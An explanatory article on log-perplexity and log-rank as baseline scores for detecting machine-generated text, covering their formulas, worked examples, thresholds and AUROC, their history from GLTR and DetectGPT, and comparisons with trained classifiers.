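# Log-perplexity and log-rank as baseline tests for machine-generated text

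## How log-perplexity and log-rank are computed and used to flag text

Log-perplexity and log-rank measure how hard a text is to predict for a language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each is an average over the text's words and word fragments. Language models mostly choose words that other language models also rate as likely, so their text tends to get lower values than human text. Researchers therefore treat a low value as a sign that a machine wrote the text, and they have used such tests since 2019. The tests take a fraction of a second and need no training on examples of machine writing. They remain baselines, the simple methods that any new detector has to outperform. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for detecting machine-made text, audio and images, still reports results for both.

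Researchers disagree about how useful log-perplexity and log-rank are. Some treat them as the standard that other methods must beat. Others put more trust in classifiers trained on large collections of human and machine text. Still others think a raw average is misleading unless it is corrected for the passage being tested. To judge these views, we need to know exactly what the scores measure.

### Tokens and next-token probabilities

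Language models operate on tokens, which are chunks of characters from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. Developers build this list with algorithms such as byte-pair encoding, which the tutorial *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) explains. The algorithm starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pairs, so common words usually become one token while rare words are split into several. In the example vocabulary in the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, "undoubtedly" is one token and "bestest" is split into several. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and many detectors still use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

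Given the beginning of a text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". In their simplified figure, the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A chatbot writes by choosing a token from such a distribution, adding it to the text and repeating.

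A detector runs the same computation over a finished text without generating anything. Suppose the next token in the text is "your". The model gave that token a probability of 0.15 and gave two other tokens higher probabilities, so its rank is 3. The detector records both numbers, then does the same for the next token, with "your" now part of the preceding text. The language model that supplies these numbers is the scoring model, and the one that wrote a machine text is the generator. They are usually different models.

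If the text fits into the scoring model's input, a single pass yields the predictions for all positions at once, each based only on the tokens to its left. The scores are therefore quick to compute. In *DetectLLM*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) measured about 0.06 seconds per text with the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and 0.6 seconds with a model of 20 billion. Log-perplexity and log-rank took almost the same time.

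Two details of the procedure change the result slightly. Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text*, start their average at the second token because the first has no preceding context. The detector must also split a text into blocks if it exceeds the scoring model's input limit, which is 1,024 tokens for GPT-2. In an example from Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, GPT-2 Large gave a perplexity (defined below) of 19.44 on one test collection with separate blocks and 16.44 with overlapping blocks, which left at least 512 tokens of context before almost every prediction. The corresponding log-perplexities are 2.97 and 2.80, so a cut-off that suits one procedure may be wrong for the other.

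### The two formulas

Take a text of n tokens. Let p₁ to pₙ be the probabilities that the scoring model gave to the tokens that occur in it, and r₁ to rₙ their ranks. With ln for the natural logarithm,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

log-rank = (ln r₁ + ln r₂ + … + ln rₙ) / n

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the same definition of log-perplexity. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) defines a token's rank as the number of tokens with a higher probability than the one that occurs, plus one. The rank has to start at 1 because the logarithm of 0 is undefined. The most probable token therefore adds ln 1 = 0 to the log-rank.

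The first formula has a minus sign because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. A token that the scoring model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61. Language models are trained to minimize this same quantity.

Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text, is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. If the scoring model gave every token in a text a probability of one in sixteen, the perplexity would be 16, as though each token were drawn from sixteen equally likely options. Since perplexity rises whenever log-perplexity rises, a detector will rank texts in the same order using either one.

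With the two formulas above, low values of either score suggest machine text, but papers differ in their signs. Many omit the minus sign and report the average of ln p as "log-likelihood", so high values suggest machine text. The order of the texts from most to least machine-like stays the same. Taguchi and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the average rank, with the same effect. The direction is easy to get wrong. Su and colleagues state in their main text that a higher rank points to a machine, but correctly state in their appendix that a lower rank does.

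### A worked example

In the following example with invented numbers, the same model scores two six-token texts, one written by a person and one by a machine.

| Token | Human: p | −ln p | Rank | ln rank | Machine: p | −ln p | Rank | ln rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 9 | 2.20 | 0.15 | 1.90 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1 | 0.00 |
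| 4 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 140 | 4.94 | 0.08 | 2.53 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 2.77 | 26 | 1.49 | | 1.50 | 1.67 | 0.41 |

The human text has a log-perplexity of 2.77 and the machine text 1.50, which correspond to perplexities of about 16 and 4.5. The log-ranks are 1.49 and 0.41. Both scores are lower for the machine text, as expected. Three of the six tokens have identical values in the two texts, so the whole difference comes from the second, fourth and sixth.

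The example also shows why the formulas divide by n. Multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, which is 0.00000006 for the human text and 0.000126 for the machine text. If the machine text were twelve tokens long, with the same six probabilities repeated, its probability would drop to 0.000000016, below that of the human text, although each token would be as predictable as before. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes an early test that put a threshold on total probability, which is reliable only when the texts are about equally long.

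Taking logarithms of the ranks also keeps a single token from dominating the average as much. In the human text, the token ranked 140 supplies 90% of the summed rank (140 out of 156), so the plain average of 26 barely reflects the other five tokens. With logarithms, that token supplies 55% of the summed log-rank. If it had ranked 14,000, which is possible in a vocabulary of 50,257, the average rank would have risen from 26 to 2,336, and the log-rank from 1.49 to 2.26.

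This matters because machine texts contain odd tokens too, such as an unusual name or a word a human editor put in. Replacing the fourth token of the machine text with one ranked 140 raises the average rank from 1.67 to 24.5, nearly the same as the human text's. The log-rank rises to 1.05, still clearly below the human text's 1.49.

Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) proposed the rank test in *GLTR* and built it into a tool that colours each word of a text by its rank: green for the ten most likely words, yellow for the rest of the top 100, red for the rest of the top 1,000 and purple beyond that. These limits are equal steps on a logarithmic scale, so the tool measured rank this way before the log-rank score was introduced. Su and colleagues credit the average of log-ranks to Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*.

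Li and colleagues provide the best recent test of how taking the logarithm of the rank affects detection. They had three open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters continue Wikipedia paragraphs, news articles and stories for about 220 tokens, and used each model to score its own output. They set every cut-off to wrongly flag about 5% of human texts. On unaltered machine text, raw rank did a little better than log-rank, catching 70.7% of texts against 67.0%. When they replaced a fifth of each machine text with human passages at random places, raw rank caught 0.1% and log-rank 12.1%.

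So the logarithm reduces the effect of odd tokens but does not remove it. Li and colleagues also tried a stronger remedy, capping how much any single token can count as evidence of a human author. With the cap, raw rank caught 21.5% of the altered texts and log-rank caught 21.6%. This near-equal result suggests that log-rank's advantage over raw rank in this test came almost entirely from its milder treatment of extreme tokens.

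### Where the two scores disagree

Log-perplexity requires only the probability of the observed token at each position. Log-rank requires no probabilities, but it does require the ordering of the vocabulary, or at least a count of the tokens ranked above the observed one. This difference matters when the scoring model belongs to a company that returns only part of its predictions. In 2023, Mitchell and colleagues could test a probability threshold on GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 Jumbo, but had to leave out log-rank because neither service gave access to the full list of predictions.

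The scores also measure different things. Su and colleagues describe a token's probability as the model's absolute confidence in it and its rank as the model's relative confidence. For example, if a story begins "Her name was", a scoring model may spread its probability over hundreds of names and give the most likely one only 0.05. If that name comes next, it has rank 1 and adds 0 to the log-rank, the most machine-like value possible. But it adds 3.00 to the log-perplexity, which is more than the average for the human text in the table. A text made only of such tokens would have a log-perplexity of 3.00 and a log-rank of 0. Compared with the machine text in the table, which scores 1.50 and 0.41, it would look more human by log-perplexity and more machine-like by log-rank.

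A token far down the scoring model's ranking is always improbable, though a token near the top can be improbable too. If a token has rank r, then r − 1 other tokens have a higher probability, and since all the probabilities sum to 1, its own probability p cannot exceed 1/r. So −ln p is never smaller than ln r, and a text's log-perplexity is never below its log-rank under the same scoring model. The gap between the two scores is wide where the model spreads probability over many tokens.

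Log-rank also does not depend on how confident the scoring model is overall. Squaring the four probabilities from the textbook example and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02, which resemble the output of a more confident model. This change raises the amount that the token "your" adds to the log-perplexity from 1.90 to 2.69, but leaves its rank at 3.

### Thresholds, false positives and AUROC

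To turn a score into a detector, someone chooses a threshold and flags every text that scores below it. In another invented example, five human texts have log-perplexities of 3.4, 3.1, 2.8, 2.5 and 1.9, and five machine texts have 2.6, 2.0, 1.7, 1.5 and 1.3. A threshold of 2.2 catches four of the five machine texts but also flags the human text at 1.9, so the false-positive rate, the share of human texts wrongly flagged, is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 1.8 reduces the false-positive rate to zero, but the detector then catches only three machine texts.

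In practice, researchers choose the false-positive rate they will accept and set the threshold to match. Li and colleagues set aside 500 human-written texts for this in each of their nine combinations of text collection and generator. At a target rate of 5%, about 25 of the 500 would be wrongly flagged as machine-generated. They then measured detection on other texts.

The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that a detector flags, which can differ widely from the share of flagged texts that are human. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 human essays and 100 machine essays with a detector that flags 5% of the human essays and 67% of the machine ones. It flags 50 human essays and 67 machine essays, so about 43% of the flagged essays were written by humans.

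To compare scores without choosing a threshold, most papers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human text. In the example, the machine text has the lower log-perplexity in 22 of the 25 possible machine-human pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

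An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score ranks pairs of human and machine text wrongly more often than correctly. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.14 for raw rank in one of its tests, meaning that the machine text had the higher average rank in 86% of pairs. Log-rank reached 0.62 on the same texts. Over the five tests in that comparison, raw rank averaged 0.58, log-rank 0.79 and log-likelihood 0.78. *DetectZoo* also reports higher AUROCs for log-rank than for raw rank, at 0.85 against 0.71 on one collection and 0.90 against 0.85 on another, both averaged over five generators from 2024 or earlier. The advantage of log-rank over raw rank is clearer in these results than in those of Li and colleagues on untouched text. Part of the reason may be that an AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, while Li and colleagues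 looked at a single strict one.

If the five human log-perplexities in the example were 3.4, 3.1, 2.8, 2.7 and 1.6, and the machine texts stayed the same, the machine text would still have the lower value in 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC would still be 0.88. But because of the one predictable human text at 1.6, a threshold that flags no human text would have to lie below that value, and it would catch two machine texts instead of three.

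Hans and colleagues therefore argue that AUROC alone is inadequate. They write that false accusations cause the worst harm, and they found that when the permitted false-positive rate is below 1%, a detector's AUROC is often unrelated to the share of machine texts it catches. They report detection at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000. Measuring a rate that low requires a great many human texts. Su and colleagues used 300 per experiment, which was common at the time, so a single false alarm already amounts to a rate of 0.33%.

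### Scoring with the generator or with a substitute

Detection is easiest when the detector can score a text with the model that wrote it. Gehrmann and colleagues call this the white-box setting, and most early experiments with simple scores such as log-perplexity and log-rank used it. Someone checking a suspicious essay can seldom do this, because the generator is unknown or its owner does not release the probabilities. The detector then has to score the text with a substitute model.

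Using a substitute assumes that language models are similar enough that text likely under one is also likely under the others. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tests perplexity with five small substitutes, which are versions of GPT-2 and the similar open model GPT-Neo with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It attributes the low perplexity of machine text under these models to overlap between their training text and that of modern generators. La Cava and Tagarelli's *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) also computes perplexity with a small GPT-Neo model regardless of the generator, but then compares it with the perplexity of a shuffled copy of the text.

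Scores from different scoring models are not interchangeable. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexity is very sensitive to how a model divides text into tokens, because the division changes n, the number of tokens in the formula. A log-perplexity of 2.0 may be ordinary for human text under one model but suspiciously low under another. Anyone who changes the scoring model has to set a new threshold.

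Even a detector with access to the generator usually lacks the prompt, the request to which the text responds, so it can't take the prompt into account when computing probabilities, as the generator did. To test how much this matters, Taguchi and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 2 chat model summarise news articles and scored the summaries with GPT-2. Without the prompt, the AUROC was 0.47 for log-likelihood and 0.49 for log-rank, no better than guessing. With the prompt, which contained the article, both were almost 1. But the comparison exaggerates the effect, because Taguchi and colleagues put a prompt only in front of the machine texts, and a summary is much easier to predict when the article precedes it, whoever wrote the summary. They also use "white-box" for a detector that knows the prompt, whereas Mitchell and colleagues use it for one that has access to the generator's probabilities.

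### Training-free scores and trained classifiers

Log-perplexity and log-rank are "zero-shot" tests, meaning they are not trained on examples of human and machine writing. Developers of a trained classifier, by contrast, adjust a model on texts of known authorship until it can tell the two kinds apart. OpenAI's GPT-2 detectors, an early example, start from RoBERTa, a language model suited to classification, and learned from millions of GPT-2 samples. Such a classifier can pick up on any regularity in its training examples, including ones that a single average would miss, but it may also learn features that belong only to those examples.

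Text is out of distribution for a detector when it differs from the detector's training data in topic, language, generator or sampling method (the rule the generator uses to pick a token from its probabilities). In 2023, Mitchell and colleagues compared the RoBERTa detectors with their own training-free method. The detectors did about as well as that method on English news, but they did much worse on English medical text and failed altogether on German. Developers have since trained classifiers on far more varied collections, so this result is better evidence about the detectors of that time than about trained detectors in general.

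Training-free scores still depend on data, because someone has to choose the threshold using particular texts. They also depend on the scoring model's training data. If the model has seen little German, it will give low probabilities to German sentences by people and machines alike, and a threshold chosen on English news will miss nearly every machine-generated German text. Human writing that is very easy for the model to predict, such as a standard legal clause, can fall below the threshold and be wrongly flagged.

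## The view that the two simple scores are the standard to beat

Many researchers think a new detector has shown little until it beats log-perplexity and log-rank. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2023) listed log-likelihood, which is log-perplexity with the sign reversed, among the most popular baselines. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) still includes it as "a simple baseline" in a comparison of 16 detectors.

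One argument for treating the two scores as the standard to beat is that they require no labelled examples of human and machine writing. Their formulas have no adjustable weights, so the scores can't overfit, meaning they can't absorb the quirks of one collection and then fail on the next. A threshold chosen on one collection can still fail on another, however. Anyone with the same text and scoring model gets the same number and can trace it to the tokens that produced it, which they can't do in the same way for the output of a trained classifier with hundreds of millions of weights.

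The scores also show how much a more elaborate detector adds. DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2023, compares a text's probability with that of slightly reworded copies. When Su and colleagues ran it with 50 reworded copies of each text, it reached an average AUROC of 0.93 on news articles. Log-rank, which needs a single pass over the text, reached 0.84, so the extra computation improved detection there. On stories, DetectGPT averaged 0.949 and log-rank 0.950. Without the log-rank result, a reader would probably have attributed DetectGPT's high score on stories to the 50 copies.

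### The first tests in 2019

Gehrmann and colleagues built GLTR on the assumption that text generators choose too often from a limited set of words to which they assign high probability. They proposed three tests, which measure the probability of each word, its rank, and the entropy of the scoring model's prediction. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many words and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. The researchers expected low entropy in machine text because the preceding words should be familiar to the scoring model and make its next prediction overconfident.

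To check the first two tests, Gehrmann and colleagues took 50 articles from each of six sources, three human and three machine. The human texts came from children's books, the New York Times, and scientific abstracts in *Nature* and *Science*. Two of the machine sources were samples from the largest GPT-2 model, one drawn from its 40 most likely tokens at each step and the other at a low "temperature", a setting that favours likely tokens. The third was Heliograf, the Washington Post's automatic system for reporting local sports and elections. They fitted a simple classifier, a logistic regression, to two human and two machine sources, tested it on the remaining two, and repeated this for every combination.

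With GPT-2 as the scoring model, the average probability of a text's words gave an AUROC of 0.71. The shares of words in GLTR's four rank bands (top 10, top 100, top 1,000 and the rest) gave 0.87. A "bag of words", which records only which words a text contains and how often, gave 0.63. BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words from the context on both sides, gave nearly the same results as GPT-2, with 0.70 for probability and 0.85 for rank. Human texts used words outside GPT-2's top 100 about 2.4 times as often as machine texts.

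These figures favour rank over probability too strongly because the first test averaged plain probabilities rather than their logarithms. A plain average barely reflects how improbable a rare word is. In the human text in the worked example above, raising the fourth token's probability from 0.001 to 0.02 would change the plain average only from 0.179 to 0.182, while the log-perplexity would drop from 2.77 to 2.27. The average-probability result also varied widely between train-test combinations, with a spread of 0.25 against 0.07 for the rank bands.

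The human and machine texts also differed in genre. A scientific abstract is harder to predict than a sports report, whoever writes it, so some of the measured difference may come from subject matter. The rank result also depended on training, since the classifier learned from labelled articles how much weight to give each band. The experiment does show that the rank bands carried over to unfamiliar sources much better than vocabulary did.

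GLTR was meant to help people judge texts, so Gehrmann and colleagues also tested the coloured display on 35 students in a university language-processing class. Each student had 90 seconds to judge five texts without the display and, after a short tutorial, five with it. Accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. Three of the five texts in each round came from machines, so a student who answered "machine" every time would have scored 60%, which is better than students did without the display but clearly worse than they did with it. Students always used the display in the second round, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The display also prompted students to notice other patterns, such as a GPT-2 story that kept repeating the name Pérez and never used "he".

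OpenAI's test of the same year, in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, came closer to log-perplexity. OpenAI used the largest GPT-2 to calculate each text's total probability, then applied a threshold to decide which texts to flag. Half of the texts were human-written. When the other half came from top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most likely tokens (here 40), the test classified 83% to 85% of texts correctly. Accuracy fell to 76% when OpenAI fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews but kept the original GPT-2 as the scoring model. Someone can therefore make machine-generated text harder for a fixed detector to identify by fine-tuning the generator on a particular kind of text.

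OpenAI noted that a classifier based on word counts did better than the probability threshold. This seems to contradict Gehrmann and colleagues, whose bag of words did worst. The results probably differ because OpenAI's classifier was trained and tested on GPT-2 output, while the bag of words was trained on only 200 articles and tested on sources that were not in its training data. The early evidence therefore supports the simple scores mainly where labelled examples of the relevant text are missing.

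### Who introduced log-rank

Later papers credit log-rank to different sources. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese text, and *DetectZoo* both credit Gehrmann and colleagues. *Training-free LLM-generated Text Detection by Mining Token Probability Sequences* (2024) and *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) credit OpenAI's 2019 report. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) credits Mitchell and colleagues, and *Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes* (2026) credits Su and colleagues.

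Of the four candidates, DetectGPT is the earliest to use log-rank in its present form. Gehrmann and colleagues counted how many words fell into each rank band and never averaged the logarithms, and OpenAI's test used total probability, not ranks. In DetectGPT, Mitchell and colleagues computed the average of log-ranks and reported results for it in early 2023. Su and colleagues took it from them a few months later as a baseline for their own methods. But Mitchell and colleagues list log-rank among four "previously proposed criteria" and cite earlier work for the whole group, rather than presenting it as their invention.

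Papers are also inconsistent about the origin of log-perplexity. Many credit it to OpenAI's report, although OpenAI's test used total probability rather than an average. *DetectoZoo* credits log-likelihood to OpenAI in its review of earlier work and to Gehrmann and colleagues in its list of detectors.

This confusion matters when readers can't tell which formula a paper used. *C-HAT-Bench* describes its "LogRank" detector as the average rank of the tokens and does not mention a logarithm. Raw rank and log-rank can give very different results, as the DetectGPT comparison shows.

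### The baselines in the DetectGPT comparison

Mitchell and colleagues avoided the GLTR experiment's genre problem by pairing each human text with a machine-generated one. They gave a generator the first 30 tokens of each news article, Wikipedia paragraph or story and let it continue. The five generators were open models ranging from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, to GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion. None had been further trained to be a chat assistant. Each model scored its own output.

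The main experiment used pure sampling, where the generator draws each token from its unaltered distribution. A second experiment drew only from the 40 most likely tokens (top-k sampling), and a third drew only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds 0.96 (top-p sampling). The table gives the AUROC of the four baselines, averaged over the five generators.

| Texts | Sampling | Log-perplexity | Log-rank | Raw rank | Entropy |
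|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Pure | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| News | Top-k | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| News | Top-p | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Wikipedia | Pure | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Wikipedia | Top-k | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Wikipedia | Top-p | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Stories | Pure | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Stories | Top-k | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
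| Stories | Top-p | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.32 |

With pure sampling, log-rank beat log-perplexity in all 15 combinations of generator and text type. Entropy did worst, and its direction was unreliable. Mitchell and colleagues found that machine text more often had higher entropy, the opposite of what GLTR assumed, so they set up the baseline to treat higher entropy as a sign of machine text. That rule was wrong more often than right on stories, which is why some values are below 0.5.

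The choice of baseline changes how impressive a new method looks. With pure sampling, DetectGPT averaged 0.92 on Wikipedia paragraphs, which is 0.10 above log-perplexity but only 0.05 above log-rank. A paper that leaves out log-rank can therefore double the apparent benefit of its method, even if every number it reports is correct.

The scores also declined with larger generators, which the averages don't show. On Wikipedia paragraphs, log-rank fell from 0.94 for GPT-2 to 0.76 for GPT-NeoX, and log-perplexity fell from 0.91 to 0.71. In 2023, Su and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven generators, adding the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model. Log-rank again beat log-perplexity, in all 21 comparisons. On text from OPT, an older Meta model of the same size, log-rank reached 0.86 for news, 0.85 for Wikipedia and 0.94 for stories. On LLaMA's text, it reached 0.88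 for stories but only 0.61 for news and 0.48 for Wikipedia, so the standard to beat was sometimes no better than guessing, even with the generator scoring its own output.

### Why log-rank might do better

Mitchell and colleagues report log-rank's advantage without explaining it. Su and colleagues suggest only that machine text may be easier to distinguish by its ranks than by its probabilities. Two more specific reasons seem to follow from the formulas.

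Log-perplexity depends more on the subject of a text than log-rank does. As in the "Her name was" example above, the scoring model's first choice adds nothing to the log-rank, but it adds more to the log-perplexity when many continuations would have made sense. The number of sensible continuations depends more on the topic than on the author. Log-rank doesn't fully remove this effect, because a generator that picks at random among a hundred equally likely names will usually pick one with a high rank number.

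The other reason is that a generator sometimes produces unlikely tokens by chance, and the three sampling methods help to test this. Suppose the scoring model gives one token a probability of 0.97. Top-p sampling with a limit of 0.96 keeps only that token. Top-k sampling with k = 40 also keeps 39 others, which share at most 0.03. If the generator draws one of these with a probability of 0.0001 and a rank of 30, the log-perplexity sum grows by 9.2 and the log-rank sum by 3.4. Such tokens make machine text look more human, especially under log-perplexity. If they caused log-rank's advantage, top-p sampling should shrink that advantage, but top-k sampling should not shrink it much.

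The results fit this prediction. On news, log-rank's lead was 0.04 with pure sampling, 0.03 with top-k and 0.01 with top-p. On Wikipedia paragraphs, it was 0.05, 0.05 and 0.03. Su and colleagues' figures show the same pattern for four generators. A small lead usually remains under top-p sampling, so chance tokens are probably not the whole explanation.

Log-perplexity and log-rank each contain some information that the other lacks, so neither reason makes log-rank a replacement for log-perplexity. Su and colleagues divided log-perplexity by log-rank and used the ratio as a score. The ratio had an average AUROC of 0.89 on Wikipedia paragraphs, compared with 0.81 for log-rank alone.

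### How researchers use the baselines now

Recent benchmarks are harder for the two scores because they use substitute scoring models and include chat assistants among the generators. La Cava and Tagarelli's 2026 paper on Luminol-AIDetect compared detectors on RAID, a public collection with eight kinds of text and 11 generators, including GPT-4. Averaged over the eight kinds, log-rank wrongly flagged 4.6% of human texts and missed 4.7% of machine texts. Log-perplexity did almost as well, at 4.8% and 5.0%, so log-rank had nearly lost the clear lead it held in 2023. Raw rank did much worse, at 20.8% and 12.4%.

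The newer methods in the comparison wrongly flagged fewer human texts than log-rank, which flagged about 4.6%. Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker successor to DetectGPT, wrongly flagged 1.7%, but it missed 4.4% of machine texts, hardly fewer than log-rank. Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models, wrongly flagged 0.5% of human texts and missed 1.7% of machine texts. Log-rank's error rate also depended heavily on the kind of text. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of human-written book passages and 10.4% of human poems.

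In *OpenTuringBench*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) used the scores on news articles from seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen. They report that all the detectors they tried separated human from machine articles with F1 scores above 0.9. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are machine-made with the share of machine-made texts that are flagged, and 1 is perfect. About 87% of the articles were machine-made, so even a detector that called every article machine-made would score about 0.82 on the class-weighted version of F1 they used.

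On the same benchmark, the simple scores did poorly at identifying whether an article was written by a human or by which of the seven models. Log-rank reached an F1 of 0.32 and log-perplexity 0.30, while the best trained classifiers reached 0.997. This is expected because a single average measures only how predictable a text is, so it cannot distinguish two models whose texts are equally predictable.

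Other researchers use the two scores as inputs to a larger detector. *LOG-AID* (Titze and Halvani, 2025), an entry in a 2025 competition called PAN, used logistic regression to combine log-perplexity under two versions of the Falcon model, log-rank, and three measures based on the models' full predictions. Some of the machine texts in the competition had been altered to seem human. LOG-AID averaged 0.827 over five measures of accuracy, slightly above the organisers' Binoculars baseline (0.818) but below their word-count baseline (0.856) and the winning entry (0.899). As in OpenAI's test six years earlier, counting words did better than measuring predictability when training examples from the same setting were available.

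### What a fair baseline report has to state

*DetectZoo* was created partly because published results for the same detector are often not comparable. Its developers attribute this to differences in how papers split text into tokens, choose thresholds and divide their data. Log-perplexity and log-rank are especially prone to this problem because each name covers a family of tests.

Researchers who report these scores must first name the scoring model. *Training-free LLM-generated Text Detection by Mining Token Probability Sequences* uses GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, *OpenTuringBench* uses the medium-sized GPT-2 and *LOG-AID* uses Falcon with 7 billion parameters, so their log-perplexities are three different measurements. Researchers must also state whether the scoring model wrote the machine texts, as in the DetectGPT comparison, or only substitutes for an unknown generator. Competing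 methods should use the same scoring model where possible, because otherwise a new detector may do better only because it uses a better language model.

Sampling settings matter just as much. In the DetectGPT comparison, switching from pure to top-p sampling raised log-perplexity's AUROC on news from 0.83 to 0.92. This gain is more than twice log-rank's lead over log-perplexity on the pure-sampled texts. If a paper tested its new method on top-p text but quoted an older baseline figure for pure sampling, the baseline would look much weaker than it is.

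Both scores are noisier on short texts because they average over fewer tokens. If tokens varied independently, a text would need to be four times as long to halve the random error. OpenAI found in 2019 that short GPT-2 outputs were harder to detect. Length can also bias a comparison. The first tokens of a text are hard to predict because they have little context, and they make up a larger share of a short text, which raises its log-perplexity. In *OpenTuringBench*, the machine articles tended to be shorter than the human ones, which would make them harder for the simple scores to detect. A fair report gives the lengths of both groups or cuts all texts to the same length.

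Readers also need the exact formula, including whether the paper took logarithms of the ranks, and an explanation of how it turned scores into verdicts. La Cava and Tagarelli passed each baseline score through a logistic regression in both of their papers, so their error rates depend on the labelled texts used to fit it, unlike an AUROC calculated directly from the raw scores. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) is a good model for studies that set a threshold. It uses separate texts for tuning, threshold-setting and testing, and keeps each human text in the same group as all its machine counterparts, so that no detector is tested on a near-copy of a text that helped set its threshold.

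Finally, evaluations should report results separately for each generator and each writing task. *DetectZoo* finds that statistical detectors, which include both simple scores, perform at nearly chance level when a model rewrites or polishes a human text, while text that a model writes from scratch is fairly easy to flag. Across its benchmarks, text from GPT-4o and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 was hardest to detect, and text from Llama 3 was easiest. A detector tested only on articles that Llama 3 wrote from scratch would therefore look far more reliable than it would be on a student essay that GPT-4o had polished.

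## The view that trained classifiers are better once their training data is broad

Other researchers think that log-perplexity and log-rank discard most of the evidence in a text. If a standard legal clause and a chatbot's essay both have a log-perplexity of 2.0, a log-perplexity test classifies them the same way, although their wording has little in common. A trained classifier takes the words themselves as input and can use any regularity that separates the human from the machine texts in its training examples.

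Critics of trained classifiers usually object that they fail on unfamiliar text, as the RoBERTa detectors did on German in 2023. Defenders attribute these failures to narrow training data. If all the machine texts in a collection come from one generator, the classifier can't distinguish features of machine text in general from features of that generator's text. Thorat (2026), in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, suspects that many public collections also contain accidental clues. A language model with only 4 million parameters reached an AUROC of 0.967 on the RAID collection, close to much larger classifiers, which suggests that superficial features are enough to do well there.

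Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, gives an example of such a clue. The task was to recognise machine-written solutions to problems. All the training problems were mathematical, but 84% of the test problems came from other subjects, mainly business. The heading "Final Answer:", which is typical of the model DeepSeek-R1, occurred in 93.6% of the training texts and in none of the test texts. Condrey's first classifier had an F1 of 0.97 on texts like its training data and 0.69 on the test. Adding seven general measures of vocabulary, such as the share of words that occur only once, improved the test result by just 0.009, so better features apparently could not make up for the missing subjects.

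### How a word-count classifier works

The simplest trained classifier counts words. Its developer lists the words and pairs of adjacent words in the training texts, then turns each text into a row of numbers, one for each entry. In a common weighting called TF-IDF, the number is the entry's count in the text multiplied by the logarithm of N/d, where N is the number of training texts and d is the number that contain the entry. A word that occurs twice in a text and appears in 1 of every 100 training texts gets 2 × ln 100 ≈ 9.2. A word that appears in every training text gets 0, although most software adds a constant so that common words keep some influence.

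Logistic regression then gives each entry a weight, positive if the entry suggests a machine wrote the text and negative if it suggests a person did. It multiplies each entry by its weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum s into a probability of machine authorship, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A sum of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts the weights so that these probabilities fit the known labels as well as possible.

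A classifier of this kind can detect favourite words and stock phrases, but it captures almost nothing about word order. For example, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have identical word counts and share three of their four word pairs.

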